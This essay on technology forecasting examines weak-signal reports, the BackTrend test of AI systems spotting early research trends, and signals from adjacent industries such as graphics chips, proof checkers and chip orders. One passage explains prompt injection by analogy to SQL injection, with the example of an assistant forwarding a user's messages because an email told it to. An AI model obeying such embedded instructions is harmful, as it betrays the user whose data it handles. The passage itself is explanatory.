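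Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues compared many forecasts from different sources in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). Quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates, while experts were best at predicting whether something would happen at all. Short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early, so planners cannot correct for the errors by adding a few years to each forecast.

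Like Albright's, this study could score only predictions that someone had made, so it counts false alarms but not the innovations that nobody predicted. Critics of the 1937 report make the opposite mistake. They list what it missed and usually ignore what it got right. A full assessment would need a list of predictions and a separate list of the innovations that turned out to matter.

### Language models, year by year

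Language models are a better test case because researchers published many of the early results and several forecasters left dated predictions. The turning point was OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, which made chatbots a mass product within weeks.

In September 2016, a panel of AI researchers published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford University. It covered eight areas of life, from transport to entertainment, and noted that language research was shifting towards systems that could hold a dialogue. But it treated language as one branch of AI among many and did not describe a text model that could write essays, answer medical questions and program computers.

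Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. Three individuals also published useful predictions: the language researcher Sebastian Ruder in *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived* (2018), the essayist Gwern Branwen in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), and Daniel Kokotajlo, who studied AI risk, in *What 2026 looks like* (2021).

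| Year | Sign | Reason to discount it then | Dated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer, which beats older designs at translation | It was one of many new designs, with few tests beyond translation | Grace's survey: even chance that AI writes good high-school essays by 2026 and outperforms people at every task by 2061 |
| 2018 | OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT learn from ordinary text, then adapt to many tasks | Each task still needed extra training | Ruder: such models will become a standard tool of language research |
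| 2019 | GPT-2 writes coherent paragraphs | Its longer texts soon lost the thread | Eulaerts and colleagues: 256 weak signals, none about language models |
| 2020 | GPT-3, over 100 times larger, handles new tasks after seeing a few examples | It often made things up, and few people had access | Branwen: still larger models will keep gaining general abilities |
| 2021 | GitHub Copilot completes programmers' code | Programmers had to correct much of it | Kokotajlo: by 2022, companies will have adapted large models into entertaining but erratic chatbots |
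| 2022 | OpenAI uses human ratings to train models to follow instructions | Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for science, after three days of criticism | Grace's second survey: AI outperforms people at every task by about 2060 |

The signs were public and fairly strong by 2020, and some people read them correctly. Kokotajlo's description of chatbots came more than a year before ChatGPT, and the researchers' date for when AI could write high-school essays was only about three years too late.

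But the table benefits from hindsight. It contains only signs that led to ChatGPT, and Ruder, Branwen and Kokotajlo are easy to find today because they were right. In the same years, other researchers had impressive results in game-playing programs, self-driving cars and new kinds of image network, and expected the next big change to come from those fields. A fair count would include their predictions too.

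Chatbots had recently been a false alarm. In 2016, Facebook opened its messaging service to them and companies built thousands, most of which disappointed their users. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because people had taught it to post abuse. Meta's Galactica failed two weeks before ChatGPT was released. Someone who had followed chatbots closely since 2016 had good reason to expect ChatGPT to fail too.

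Some parts of the change were also easier to predict than others. By the middle of 2020, anyone who tried GPT-3 could see that larger models were gaining new abilities, but it was much harder to foresee that hundreds of millions of people would want one. OpenAI itself introduced ChatGPT as a "research preview". ChatGPT fits the National Research Council's point about combinations because it combined an existing language model with training from human ratings and a simple chat window.

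The surveys show that the early signs did little to change researchers' opinions. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which researchers expected AI to outperform people at every task barely changed, from 2061 to about 2060. In the 2023 survey, it was 2047. Researchers' expectations apparently changed less over six years of published results than over one year in which everyone could use the product, though the comparison is loose because the date concerns far more than language models.

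### What the European lists caught

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published four lists of weak signals since 2019. The first had no entry for language models, partly because of the counting methods described earlier and partly because of its data. The search ran in the summer of 2019 but covered peer-reviewed publications only up to the end of 2018. OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019 and, as with the first GPT, published the report on it independently, so such a database would not have included it anyway.

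Later lists give a rough idea of how the other AI entries fared.

| Entry | List | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Generative adversarial networks | 2019 | They produced convincing fake images before other methods overtook them |
| Long short-term memory networks | 2019 | Transformers replaced them in most language work |
| Residual networks | 2019 | Their main idea became a standard part of large networks, including transformers |
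| Federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay on users' devices | 2020 | It grew into six separate entries on the 2024 list |
| Text-to-image synthesis | 2020 | It became hugely popular in 2022 |
| Pointer-generator networks, which summarise text | 2020 | General language models took over the task |

The method clearly succeeded with federated learning, at least in predicting what researchers would write about. It also succeeded with text-to-image synthesis, but Eulaerts and colleagues singled out generative adversarial networks as the tools for it, and the popular programs of 2022 mostly used a different technique. The forecast would have helped a reader prepare for easily made fake pictures, but not one deciding which technique to invest in.

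An idea can drop off the list even if it succeeded. Residual networks are missing from the 2024 list because everyone uses the idea, while long short-term memory networks are missing because most language researchers have moved on. Telling such cases apart requires checking each entry by hand several years later.

*Weak signals in Science and Technologies in 2021* (Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues, 2022) reported 93 signals from a search in the first quarter of 2022, less than a year before ChatGPT was released. The named entries include health chatbots and fake news detection, but not language models. The software also found numerous signals about neural networks, but the team left them out of the report, along with those about Covid-19. The year before, the team had combined its neural-network signals into a single cluster.

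This resembles Wohlstetter's problem. The search picked up unusual activity in the right field, but so much of it that individual signs no longer stood out. The report left them out, which made sense because it was meant to tell policymakers something new and everyone already knew that neural networks were important. But as a result, readers learned nothing about which kind of neural network was about to matter.

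The 2024 report does have an entry for "Large language models", but it came out in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT. According to era.gv.at (2025), an Austrian website on European research, it is the fourth report of its kind, so the series apparently had a gap when AI was changing fastest. Eulaerts and colleagues used publications up to June 2023 for the report and presented all 221 entries as early-stage technologies.

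The lists also didn't help much in setting priorities. *Technologies at a very early stage of development* (Joanny, Giraldi and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up to the first list, found that Europe had vulnerabilities in 179 of the 256 signals, or 70%, which is far too many to guide a minister who can fund only five programmes.

### Reconstructing the signs of 25 AI topics

The language-model case is only one success, and a critic could say that someone picked the signs to fit the story. Zhou and colleagues instead applied fixed rules to many topics. Their test, BackTrend, starts with the 25 AI entries in the Joint Research Centre's 2024 report. They treat these entries as mature topics, although the report presents them as emerging, so how weak a signal seems again depends on who is assessing it.

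For these topics, they collected about 278,000 papers from 2019 to 2024. They used a language model to extract up to two research directions from the abstract of each paper from before 2024. A direction could be a problem, such as how to check that a person's data has been removed from a model, or a method, such as a way to delete the data without retraining the model. After software merged near-duplicates, about 133,000 candidate directions remained.

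For each candidate and year, the researchers calculated its share of the topic's papers, leaving out surveys:

Share = papers supporting the direction / all papers on the topic

A candidate then had to pass four tests.

| Test | Requirement | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | From its starting year to 2023, the share fits a rising exponential curve | Directions that stayed flat, declined or appeared in only one year |
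| Later rise | The 2024 share is at least 1.2 times the highest earlier share | Directions that had already peaked |
| Persistence | A problem's 2023 share is at least 80% of its peak since the starting year. A method's share never falls below 80% of the previous year's, unless the previous year had no more than one paper | Brief fashions |
| Faint start | Before the starting year, the share never exceeded the starting year's share or 60% of the 2023 share, whichever is larger | Directions that were already established |

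Language models that look up documents passed easily. Their share grew about 2.2-fold a year until 2023, and in 2024 it was far above the required 1.2 times the earlier peak.

Candidates with very few papers can also pass. One method in federated learning passed with no papers in 2019 or 2020, one in 2021, none in 2022 and three in 2023. Two experts therefore reviewed all 125 candidates that passed and rejected 59, nearly always because the yearly figures did not show a convincing rise. That left 34 problems and 32 methods.

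Three of the tests use only information available at the end of 2023. The later-rise test needs data from 2024, so no forecaster could have applied it in time, and it makes a big difference. In research on self-supervised image networks, which learn from unlabelled pictures, contrastive pretraining went from 1 paper in 2019 to 65 in 2023, or 11% of that year's papers on the topic. In 2024, only 7 of 664 papers cited the early work. Zhou and colleagues note that a forecaster in 2023 would have wrongly named this method.

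However, the method had not failed; researchers had moved it to transformers, which fell outside the topic. Similarly, the federated-learning method with four papers was noise in one topic but an accepted sign in a broader one. Whether an early sign comes true can depend on how someone defines the field.

### How well AI systems found the signs

Zhou and colleagues required seven AI systems to name at least ten early problems and ten early methods for each topic. Three language models answered from memory, two received 50 relevant papers, and two research agents searched for papers in several steps. Another model judged the answers and counted an answer only if it named the same specific direction as a sign on the experts' list.

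The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of answers that are right) with recall (the share of signs that the system finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| System | Source of its answers | F1 | Signs found in its top ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Memory | 10.1% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Memory | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| DR-Tulu-8B | Search | 6.0% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 papers | 4.4% | 12.7% |
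| Tongyi DeepResearch | Search | 5.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50 papers | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Memory | 5.3% | 8.4% |

The F1 scores look worse than they are. Most topics have only one or two accepted signs of each kind, so a system that gives ten answers is bound to get most of them wrong. If there are two signs and a system finds both, its precision is 20% and its recall is 100%:

2 × 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 + 1) = 33%

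Across the whole test, a system that gave exactly ten answers each time and found every sign once would average about 33%. The best system's score of roughly 10% is therefore nearly a third of the practical maximum. By the measure in the last column, which is easier to interpret, the best system still missed more than four out of five signs.

All seven systems were better at finding problems than at finding methods. This makes sense because researchers can often see what is wrong with a technology years before anyone knows which of several solutions will work. A forecaster might do better to predict that companies will need a way to delete personal data from AI models than to bet on a particular technique.

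More searching helped only up to a point. Tongyi DeepResearch found 6.6% of the signs without searching, 16.6% with three rounds of searching, 18.2% with eight rounds, and 10.4% with no limit. This was one system on a small test, but the result fits Wohlstetter's finding that more material can make the important part harder to pick out.

Zhou and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's mistakes into four types. One accepted sign for machine unlearning, which means removing data from a trained model, is federated unlearning, which does this for models trained across many devices. The examples below are invented.

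| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Topic drift: the answer moves to a neighbouring question | Protecting privacy during federated learning |
| Wrong level of detail | Deleting data |
| Similar words, different meaning | "Unlearnable" data, which people alter so that models cannot learn from them |
| Incomplete coverage | Federated unlearning, but none of the topic's other signs |

Someone given the answer "deleting data" in 2021 would have had a useful hint, but not enough to choose a research project. The strict marking suits an investor choosing between techniques, but it is probably too harsh for a government that only wants to know which problems are coming.

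The experts' list for language models also leaves out "reasoning abilities in large language models", "code generation models" and "long-context language models". The experts rejected these because their yearly figures did not start low and then rise exponentially. Reasoning and programming have since become central to the AI industry, so a system that named either one could have lost marks for an answer a policymaker would have wanted.

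### The false alarms that BackTrend cannot count

BackTrend has a more basic limit as a test of foresight, because it starts from topics that had succeeded by 2024. The systems were given machine unlearning as a topic that would matter and only had to find what came before it. A real forecaster in 2021 would have had to choose among hundreds of topics, including many that later faded. The test leaves out the topics that faded, so it cannot show how often a scanner would have flagged one of them.

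It does offer some evidence of the problem. Seven of the 25 topics had no accepted sign. Some, such as multimodal AI, which combines text with images or sound, grew mainly through ideas that had barely appeared in their earlier papers. Others had too few papers to measure. The right answer for these seven was that there was nothing to find, but no system ever gave it, and they named about six signs each time on average.

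In multimodal AI, 3,943 of the 4,469 candidate directions appeared in only one year before 2024. Only 25 of those, about 0.6%, rose in 2024. A forecaster who had flagged all 3,943 would have raised more than 150 false alarms for each success. According to Zhou and colleagues, nothing in the publication record at the end of 2023 distinguished those 25 from the rest. Someone who knew the researchers or had tried their programs might have done better than a forecaster relying on paper counts.

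Researchers could use the same method to measure false alarms. They would list every AI topic that was active in 2019, including those that later faded, apply the three tests that need no later data, and count how many of the flagged topics grew over the following years.

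## Do other industries show AI developments early?

BackTrend and the European lists are based on searches of research publications. But some of the changes that matter most to AI start in other industries, and a search of AI papers finds them late or not at all. An adjacent industry can show AI developments early in four ways.

| Connection to AI | What a forecaster watches | Example |
|---|---|---|
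| The industry makes a component that AI developers will use | The component's speed and price | Graphics chips for video games |
| It lends AI a tool or method | Who is using the tool, and for what | Software that checks mathematical proofs |
| It meets the same problem first | What went wrong, and what helped | Databases that mistook data for commands |
| AI developers' demand shows up in its orders | Sales, contracts and building plans | Chip factories and power grids |

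Components, tools and shared problems in other industries can point to AI developments years ahead, but they rarely show when those developments will happen. Orders give a better idea of timing, because a chip factory or a power line takes a fairly predictable time to build, but they only show what AI companies have already decided to do.

### Fighter planes and airliners

The classic attempt to forecast one technology from another is Ralph Lenz's 1962 comparison of the top speeds of combat and transport aircraft over several decades. Lenz, who worked for the US Air Force, found that transport aircraft had reached each speed some years after combat aircraft, so a forecaster could estimate the speed of future airliners from fighters that were already flying.

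Hetman explains in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 report for NATO, that if one technology follows another by a long enough lag, the leading technology's existing record gives a long-range forecast of the other. But the lag is hard to measure. The top speeds of two kinds of aircraft, for example, rarely match exactly, so the forecaster has to estimate when one would have reached the other's speed.

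The lag also grew. *New Directions for Forecasting Air Travel Passenger Demand* (Garvett and Taneja, 1974) reports that Lenz found a lag of 6 years in the 1920s and 11 years in the 1950s. If we take the middle of each decade, transport aircraft in 1925 matched combat aircraft from 1919, and those in 1955 matched combat aircraft from 1944. Transport aircraft therefore took 30 years to make the gains that combat aircraft made in 25.

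Fighters passed the speed of sound in level flight in 1953, and fighters capable of twice that speed entered service in 1958. A lag of 11 years would put airliners at those speeds in 1964 and 1969. Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, first flew in 1969 and later carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound. Lenz's method thus worked quite well for predicting what engineers could build, but badly for predicting what airlines would buy. Only two airlines bought Concorde, which retired in 2003, and today's airliners cruise at about 85% of the speed of sound, much like those of 1960.

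Cockburn observed in *A New Phase in Aviation?* that military and civil aircraft speeds had both doubled every decade for more than 50 years, but that the factors behind this growth had changed and economic considerations increasingly dominated innovation.

Aviation's own experts also made wrong forecasts. In 1970 the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas surveyed 304 senior people in the industry. Garvett and Taneja report that half of them expected an airliner with 1,000 passengers by 1990 and a nuclear-powered one by 1995, but no airline has ever flown either.

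### How to test a lead

If one technology has tended to develop ahead of another, forecasters can trust that pattern more when there is a reason for it. Hetman considers forecasting from such a lead justified only if one technology's progress causes the other's or both have a common cause. Military and civilian aircraft meet this condition, since air forces paid for much of the work on jet engines that airliners later used.

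A stable lag is another good sign, but a weaker one than it looks. Suppose that two series both double every T years and that the first is always r times as large as the second. The second then reaches each level after a constant lag:

Lag = T × log₂(r)

If speeds double every ten years and combat aircraft are 1.5 times as fast as airliners, airliners lag by about six years. The lag would be the same even if fighters had no influence on airliner design, so smooth growth in both series is poor evidence of a connection. Better evidence would be the leading series suddenly speeding up or stalling and the other doing the same after the usual lag. Aircraft fail this test, because airliners stopped getting faster around 1960, while fighters were still gaining speed.

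The forecaster should also test the lead on data that wasn't used to find it. Someone who compares AI progress with 200 industries, each with a 5% chance of seeming to lead it by luck, will find about ten false leads. If each false lead has the same 5% chance of passing a test on new data, then on average one will survive for every two such searches.

AI has had few major turning points, so new data are scarce. A forecaster usually cannot wait for three more breakthroughs to see whether graphics chips precede them too, and so relies mostly on the causal reason for expecting the pattern to hold.

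### How video games supplied AI's chips

A video game has to calculate the colours of millions of pixels many times a second. The arithmetic for each pixel is simple and much the same as for its neighbours, so graphics chips do many of these calculations at once. The calculations in a neural network are also mostly simple multiplications and additions that a chip can do at once. Gamers paid for the development of hardware that AI researchers could later buy in a shop.

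Oh and Jung (2004) ran a small neural network for finding text in images on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro, a graphics card for games. A network normally multiplies one list of inputs by one list of weights at a time. Oh and Jung combined many of these lists into a single large multiplication, which used the whole chip and made the system about 20 times faster.

However, the paper described how to run a network but not how to train one, which takes far more computing, as Tramel (2025) points out in *CUDA Perceptron in 2008*. In 2006, Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues at Microsoft trained an image-recognition network entirely on a graphics chip, but this was only about three times as fast as using an ordinary processor. Anyone looking for a major breakthrough could easily have dismissed that result.

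These chips were also awkward to program, because researchers initially had to write their calculations as if they were drawing pictures. Gauntt (2010) lists some of the steps that made programming easier, including the programming language Cg in 2002 and the GeForce 8 chips of 2006, which could store more precise numbers efficiently. In 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, a set of tools for writing general programs for its graphics chips.

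The gains had grown by 2009, when Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford reported training some large networks up to 70 times as fast as on an ordinary processor. At that rate, a ten-week training run takes a day, so a researcher can try 70 designs in the time one used to take. According to Raschka's *Machine Learning FAQ*, most of the early programs were inflexible and could not, for example, adjust the network after each image. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland published a more flexible version that did well on several image-recognition tests.

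Most AI researchers noticed the value of graphics chips only in 2012, when a team from the University of Toronto entered a network called AlexNet in the ImageNet contest. Programs in the contest had to identify the main object in a photograph. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best team. According to Physea Labs' *How did GPUs make training a deep network possible?*, training took five to six days on two consumer graphics cards. Within a few years, graphics chips had "emerged at the center of deep learning", a Berkeley professor told *Communications of the ACM*.

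### Who noticed, and who did not

A few people saw the importance of graphics chips before 2012. In a survey of neural networks on graphics hardware, Gauntt (2009) called the chips "another efficiency revolution" and compared them to backpropagation, the training method that had revived the field in the 1980s. Gauntt was right about the hardware but greatly underestimated the consequences, predicting that the chips would make certain real-time tasks cheaper.

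The best-known AI forecasts of the time didn't mention the chips. The 2008 US intelligence list of six technologies didn't include AI. In 2008 and 2009, the main American association of AI researchers held a panel on the long-term future of the field. The panel's interim report was sceptical of fears about runaway machine intelligence, but didn't discuss the hardware on which neural networks would soon advance.

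There were reasons to doubt the hundredfold speed-ups that programmers in many fields were reporting from graphics chips. The programmers often compared carefully written code for graphics chips with careless code for ordinary processors. In 2010 Victor Lee and colleagues at Intel, which sold the competing processors, tested 14 common types of calculation for *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* and found that the graphics chip was only 2.5 times as fast on average.

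A forecaster who followed these developments would have had about eight years' notice from the 2004 paper and three from the Stanford result. By 2009, the forecaster could reasonably have predicted that researchers would train much larger networks. It was still unclear whether larger networks would also be much more accurate, and most specialists in image recognition were using other methods.

### Paid labelling as a second borrowed input

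AlexNet also needed 1.2 million labelled training photographs, and the labelling relied on a tool from online retail. Workers labelled the photographs through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people earn small sums for short tasks. Amazon opened the site in 2005, having developed it for its own shop because computers struggled to recognise duplicate product pages.

Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, first considered paying students to collect and label the pictures, but calculated that they would need decades. About 49,000 people in 167 countries did the work through Mechanical Turk in a few years, and the full collection grew to about 14 million images.

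In *Cheap and Fast—But is it Good?* (2008), Rion Snow and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers label short texts, for instance by the emotion they expressed. On the emotion task, averaging about four workers' answers was enough to match one expert. A forecaster who read the paper could have concluded that large labelled collections would soon be affordable.

The advance depended on both chips and labels from online work, so someone who followed only one of those industries would have missed the other input. This limits how much any single adjacent industry can reveal.

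### Proof-checking software before the AI proofs of 2026

Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft in 2013. In 2017, its users began Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. The library had about a million lines by July 2023, when volunteers finished moving it to a new version of Lean.

There was a good causal reason to expect Lean to matter for AI. Lean checks proofs automatically, so an AI model can practise on huge numbers of problems without a human grader, and people can trust a proof that is too long for anyone to read. Lean's library also gives the model examples to learn from and definitions it can reuse.

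In December 2020, Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, gave Lean a serious test by asking for help checking a theorem he was not fully sure about. Volunteers verified the critical part in about six months. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, and a separate geometry program together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. The 2026 results on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis came with proofs that a computer could check.

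Some researchers treated proof checkers as a sign of coming AI developments. In 2019, de Moura and others challenged AI developers to win an Olympiad gold medal with proofs in Lean. A year later Christian Szegedy, then at Google, argued in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* that teaching AI to translate ordinary mathematics into checkable form could lead to very strong reasoning. These were arguments about a promising method, and no prominent forecast seems to have used the growth of Lean's library to estimate a date.

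The growth of proof-checker libraries would probably have been a poor guide to when AI mathematicians would arrive. The library of Mizar, a proof checker dating from 1973, grew to tens of thousands of theorems without any comparable advance in AI. In 1994 the anonymous *QED Manifesto* called for a computer-checked collection of all important mathematics, but little came of it for two decades. A forecaster who treated each growing library as a sign of AI mathematicians would have raised false alarms for most of that time.

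AI's progress in mathematics also did not depend entirely on Lean. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language. Lean's growth was therefore a better sign of where people would be able to trust AI's results than of when AI would produce them.

### Industries that meet the same problem first

Adjacent industries can also reveal problems before AI developers meet them. In the late 1990s, programmers learned that attackers could take over a website's database by typing a command into a form that expected something else, such as a name. The database couldn't distinguish the visitor's text from the programmer's instructions. AI assistants have the same weakness. If an assistant reads an email containing the words "forward all messages to this address", it may forward them. The programmer Simon Willison named this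 attack "prompt injection" in 2022, after the older "SQL injection".

The analogy was a good guide to the attack, but it could have made forecasters too optimistic about how easily AI companies would prevent it. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model receives both as one stream of text, so developers can't simply copy that solution.

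It is easy to choose an analogy because it supports a conclusion one already holds. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong proposed a procedure to prevent this, which the National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* describes:

1. An administrator defines the situation to forecast and, if possible, lists its possible outcomes.
2. At least five experts who are likely to know similar situations take part.
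3. They describe as many analogies as they can, without yet considering how close each one is.
4. They rate the similarity of each analogy and match its outcome to one of the possible outcomes.
5. The administrator applies a rule chosen beforehand, such as adopting the outcome of the most similar case.

For prompt injection, the experts might list SQL injection, email viruses and card fraud. The outcomes of these cases range from a reliable technical fix to a permanent cost of doing business. Joseph Martino, another forecasting specialist, suggested comparing cases on nine dimensions, including technical, economic, managerial and political ones. That would have helped with Concorde, where the technical comparison held up but the economic one did not.

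### What chip sales and building plans show

Most of what forecasters now learn from adjacent industries comes from AI companies' orders. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. EconoTimes' *TSMC's October Sales Hit Record NT$586.89 Billion, Up 59.7% From 2025* (2026) also reports that sales in the first ten months of 2026 were 43.3% higher than a year earlier. Some of this growth comes from outside AI. 黃 (2026), in *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成*, attributes the October record partly to Apple's seasonal stocking of chips for new iPhones.

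TSMC bases its own spending on demand it expects further ahead. It plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, mainly to expand its most advanced production, and a new factory usually takes two years or more to build. Memory makers have also sold their output far in advance. In October 2025, the South Korean firm SK Hynix said customers had already claimed its entire output for 2026.

Data centres need electricity and permission to build as well as chips. By November 2025, large users had asked the Texas grid operator for connections totalling about 226 gigawatts (GW), most of it for data centres. Texas's record demand was about 85 GW, so companies will not build everything they have requested. Developers often apply in several places for one project. Permission is also getting harder to obtain. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) counts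 41 local measures in ten US states in November 2026.

The funding for these projects is also visible. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) gives spending plans for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta that add up to as much as $740 billion for 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Part of this money is borrowed. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

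The lead times in the table are rough estimates of how long before the new computers start running each figure becomes available.

| Indicator | Recent figure | Lead time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | TSMC: NT$587 billion in October 2026 | A few months | Includes chips for phones |
| Chip-factory investment | TSMC: $60–64 billion in 2026 | 2 years or more | Factories can make other chips |
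| Memory orders | SK Hynix: 2026 output sold by October 2025 | About 1 year | Buyers order too much when they fear a shortage |
| Power connections | Texas: requests for 226 GW by November 2025 | 2 to 7 years | Many projects never go ahead |
| Permits and local votes | 41 US ballot measures in November 2026 | 1 to 3 years | A rejected project may move elsewhere |
| Capital spending | Four companies: up to $740 billion in 2026 | Months to 2 years | Includes warehouses and other buildings |
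| Debt | Over $300 billion of bonds in 2026 | 1 to 3 years | Lenders can be too optimistic |

Together, these figures give a good idea of how much computing power AI companies plan to have, but the seven are not independent. A company that decides to build one large data centre may issue bonds, raise its spending forecast, order chips and memory, and apply for a power connection. If that decision is a mistake, the figures will all be misleading at once.

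### From electricity to computing

Power limits how quickly computing can grow, so several groups have tried to forecast it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey in which respondents estimated the world's total hyperscale data centre capacity. Each hyperscale data centre uses about as much electricity as 100,000 households.

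| Source | Capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|
| International Energy Agency | 62–108 GW |
| Median expert | 92 GW |
| Median superforecaster | 86 GW |
| Median member of the public | 83 GW |

Capacity was 36 GW in 2024, so the experts expected it to grow 2.6-fold in six years, or to double about every four and a half years. In an earlier round, the median expert on the same panel predicted that AI would use 7% of American electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040. All American data centres, including those not used for AI, consumed about 4.4% in 2023.

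Computing will grow faster than electricity use because each new generation of chips does more work per watt. Hetman describes a simple way to handle this, which is to forecast two quantities separately and multiply them. Suppose that computing per watt doubles every two years. It would then grow eightfold in six years, and total computing would grow about 20-fold:

2.6 × 8 ≈ 20

A forecaster can use such an estimate to check a trend in AI. If the trend requires 100 times as much computing by 2030 and the estimate allows for only 20 times as much, companies would have to find the remaining factor of five elsewhere, such as by moving computers from other uses to AI. Falling orders or widespread permit refusals would also be a reason to expect slower growth a year or two later.

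### What orders leave out

Orders are little help in predicting what AI models will be able to do. The experts' capacity forecast was close to the energy agency's, but their forecast of ability in the same survey was very poor. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so a few lucky answers could change the score a lot, but the forecast was still about five years too late.

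Chip sales gave no early sign of ChatGPT either. In the quarter that ended a month before its release, Nvidia's total sales were 17% lower than a year earlier, because demand for gaming chips had fallen. Its sales to data centres had risen 31%, which was healthy growth but did not suggest a major change. A year later, data-centre sales were almost four times as high. In this case, the surge in orders followed the AI development, so it was useful only for predicting what companies would build next.

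Orders also don't show whether the spending will pay off. Phillips (2026) notes in *Taiwan Semiconductor Booked a Record NT$587 Billion Month* that TSMC's shares lost 9.7% in three trading days shortly after the company reported record monthly sales. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not take high sales as proof that the spending would pay off. Some of the experts in the survey thought the building boom was a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in enough revenue to justify it.

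### The false lead from driverless cars

Heavy investment in the 2010s seemed to show that cars would be the first great success of modern AI. In *Gauging investment in self-driving cars* (2017), Cameron Kerry and Jack Karsten of the Brookings Institution counted about $80 billion of investments and deals in three years. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel by 2021. Patents, job advertisements and test vehicles on public roads all seemed to support the same conclusion about cars.

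They agreed partly because companies were copying one another. No large carmaker wanted to be the only one without a driverless programme. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the driverless-car company they had backed. At the end of 2024, driverless cars provided only 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States.

The investors were right that driverless cars would work, since driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, but they were wrong about the date and about which use of AI would spread first. Investment figures did not reflect the fact that a car has to handle rare situations safely before anyone can sell it, whereas millions of people will use a chatbot that makes mistakes.

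The driverless-car boom was a false alarm about cars, but it helped AI in a way that few people expected, by producing a labelling industry that language models needed. Scale AI, founded in 2016, began by labelling camera images for developers of these cars. OpenAI later used contractors from Scale AI, among others, for the human ratings that taught its models to follow instructions.

### Are outsiders better at seeing solutions?

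The National Research Council warned that experts can miss solutions in neighbouring fields, and there is some evidence that outsiders find them. In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied 166 scientific problems that companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website that offers prizes for solutions. People were more likely to win when the problem lay further from their own field. However, people chose which problems to attempt, so outsiders may have entered only when they already knew a method that would work.

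Nikolaus Franke, Marion Poetz and Martin Schreier avoided this difficulty in *Integrating Problem Solvers from Analogous Markets in New Product Ideation* (2014) by approaching people themselves. They asked 213 carpenters, roofers and inline skaters how to improve carpenters' breathing masks, roofers' safety belts and skaters' knee pads, all safety gear that people often leave off because it is uncomfortable. Ideas from people in the other two fields were more novel, on average, than those from people who used the gear, but harder to put into practice immediately.

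Both studies looked at how people solve problems, and neither tested whether outsiders can predict which solution will succeed, or when. A forecasting team could reasonably ask database engineers or fraud investigators how they would tackle a weakness in AI systems and add their answers to its list of possibilities. It would still need people who know AI to judge which of those answers developers could use.

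## How often have unlikely AI outcomes come true?

Nobody knows the overall rate, because there is no complete list of the AI outcomes that forecasters once thought unlikely. But several groups have recorded probabilities since 2021, and many of their questions now have answers. AI abilities improved much faster than the earliest of these forecasts implied. Later forecasts were closer, and some developments came more slowly than forecasters expected.

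The answers can be used to check forecasters' calibration, or how closely their probabilities match how often the events happen. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened at about the predicted rate, but forecasts were systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas, which could well include AI.

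### Competition mathematics

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting contest on four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which most people would score below 50%. The best AI score was then 6.9%. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score on each benchmark as of June 30 in each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. Steinhardt (2022) compared the first round of forecasts with the results in *AI Forecasting One Year In*.

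| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising pictures that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

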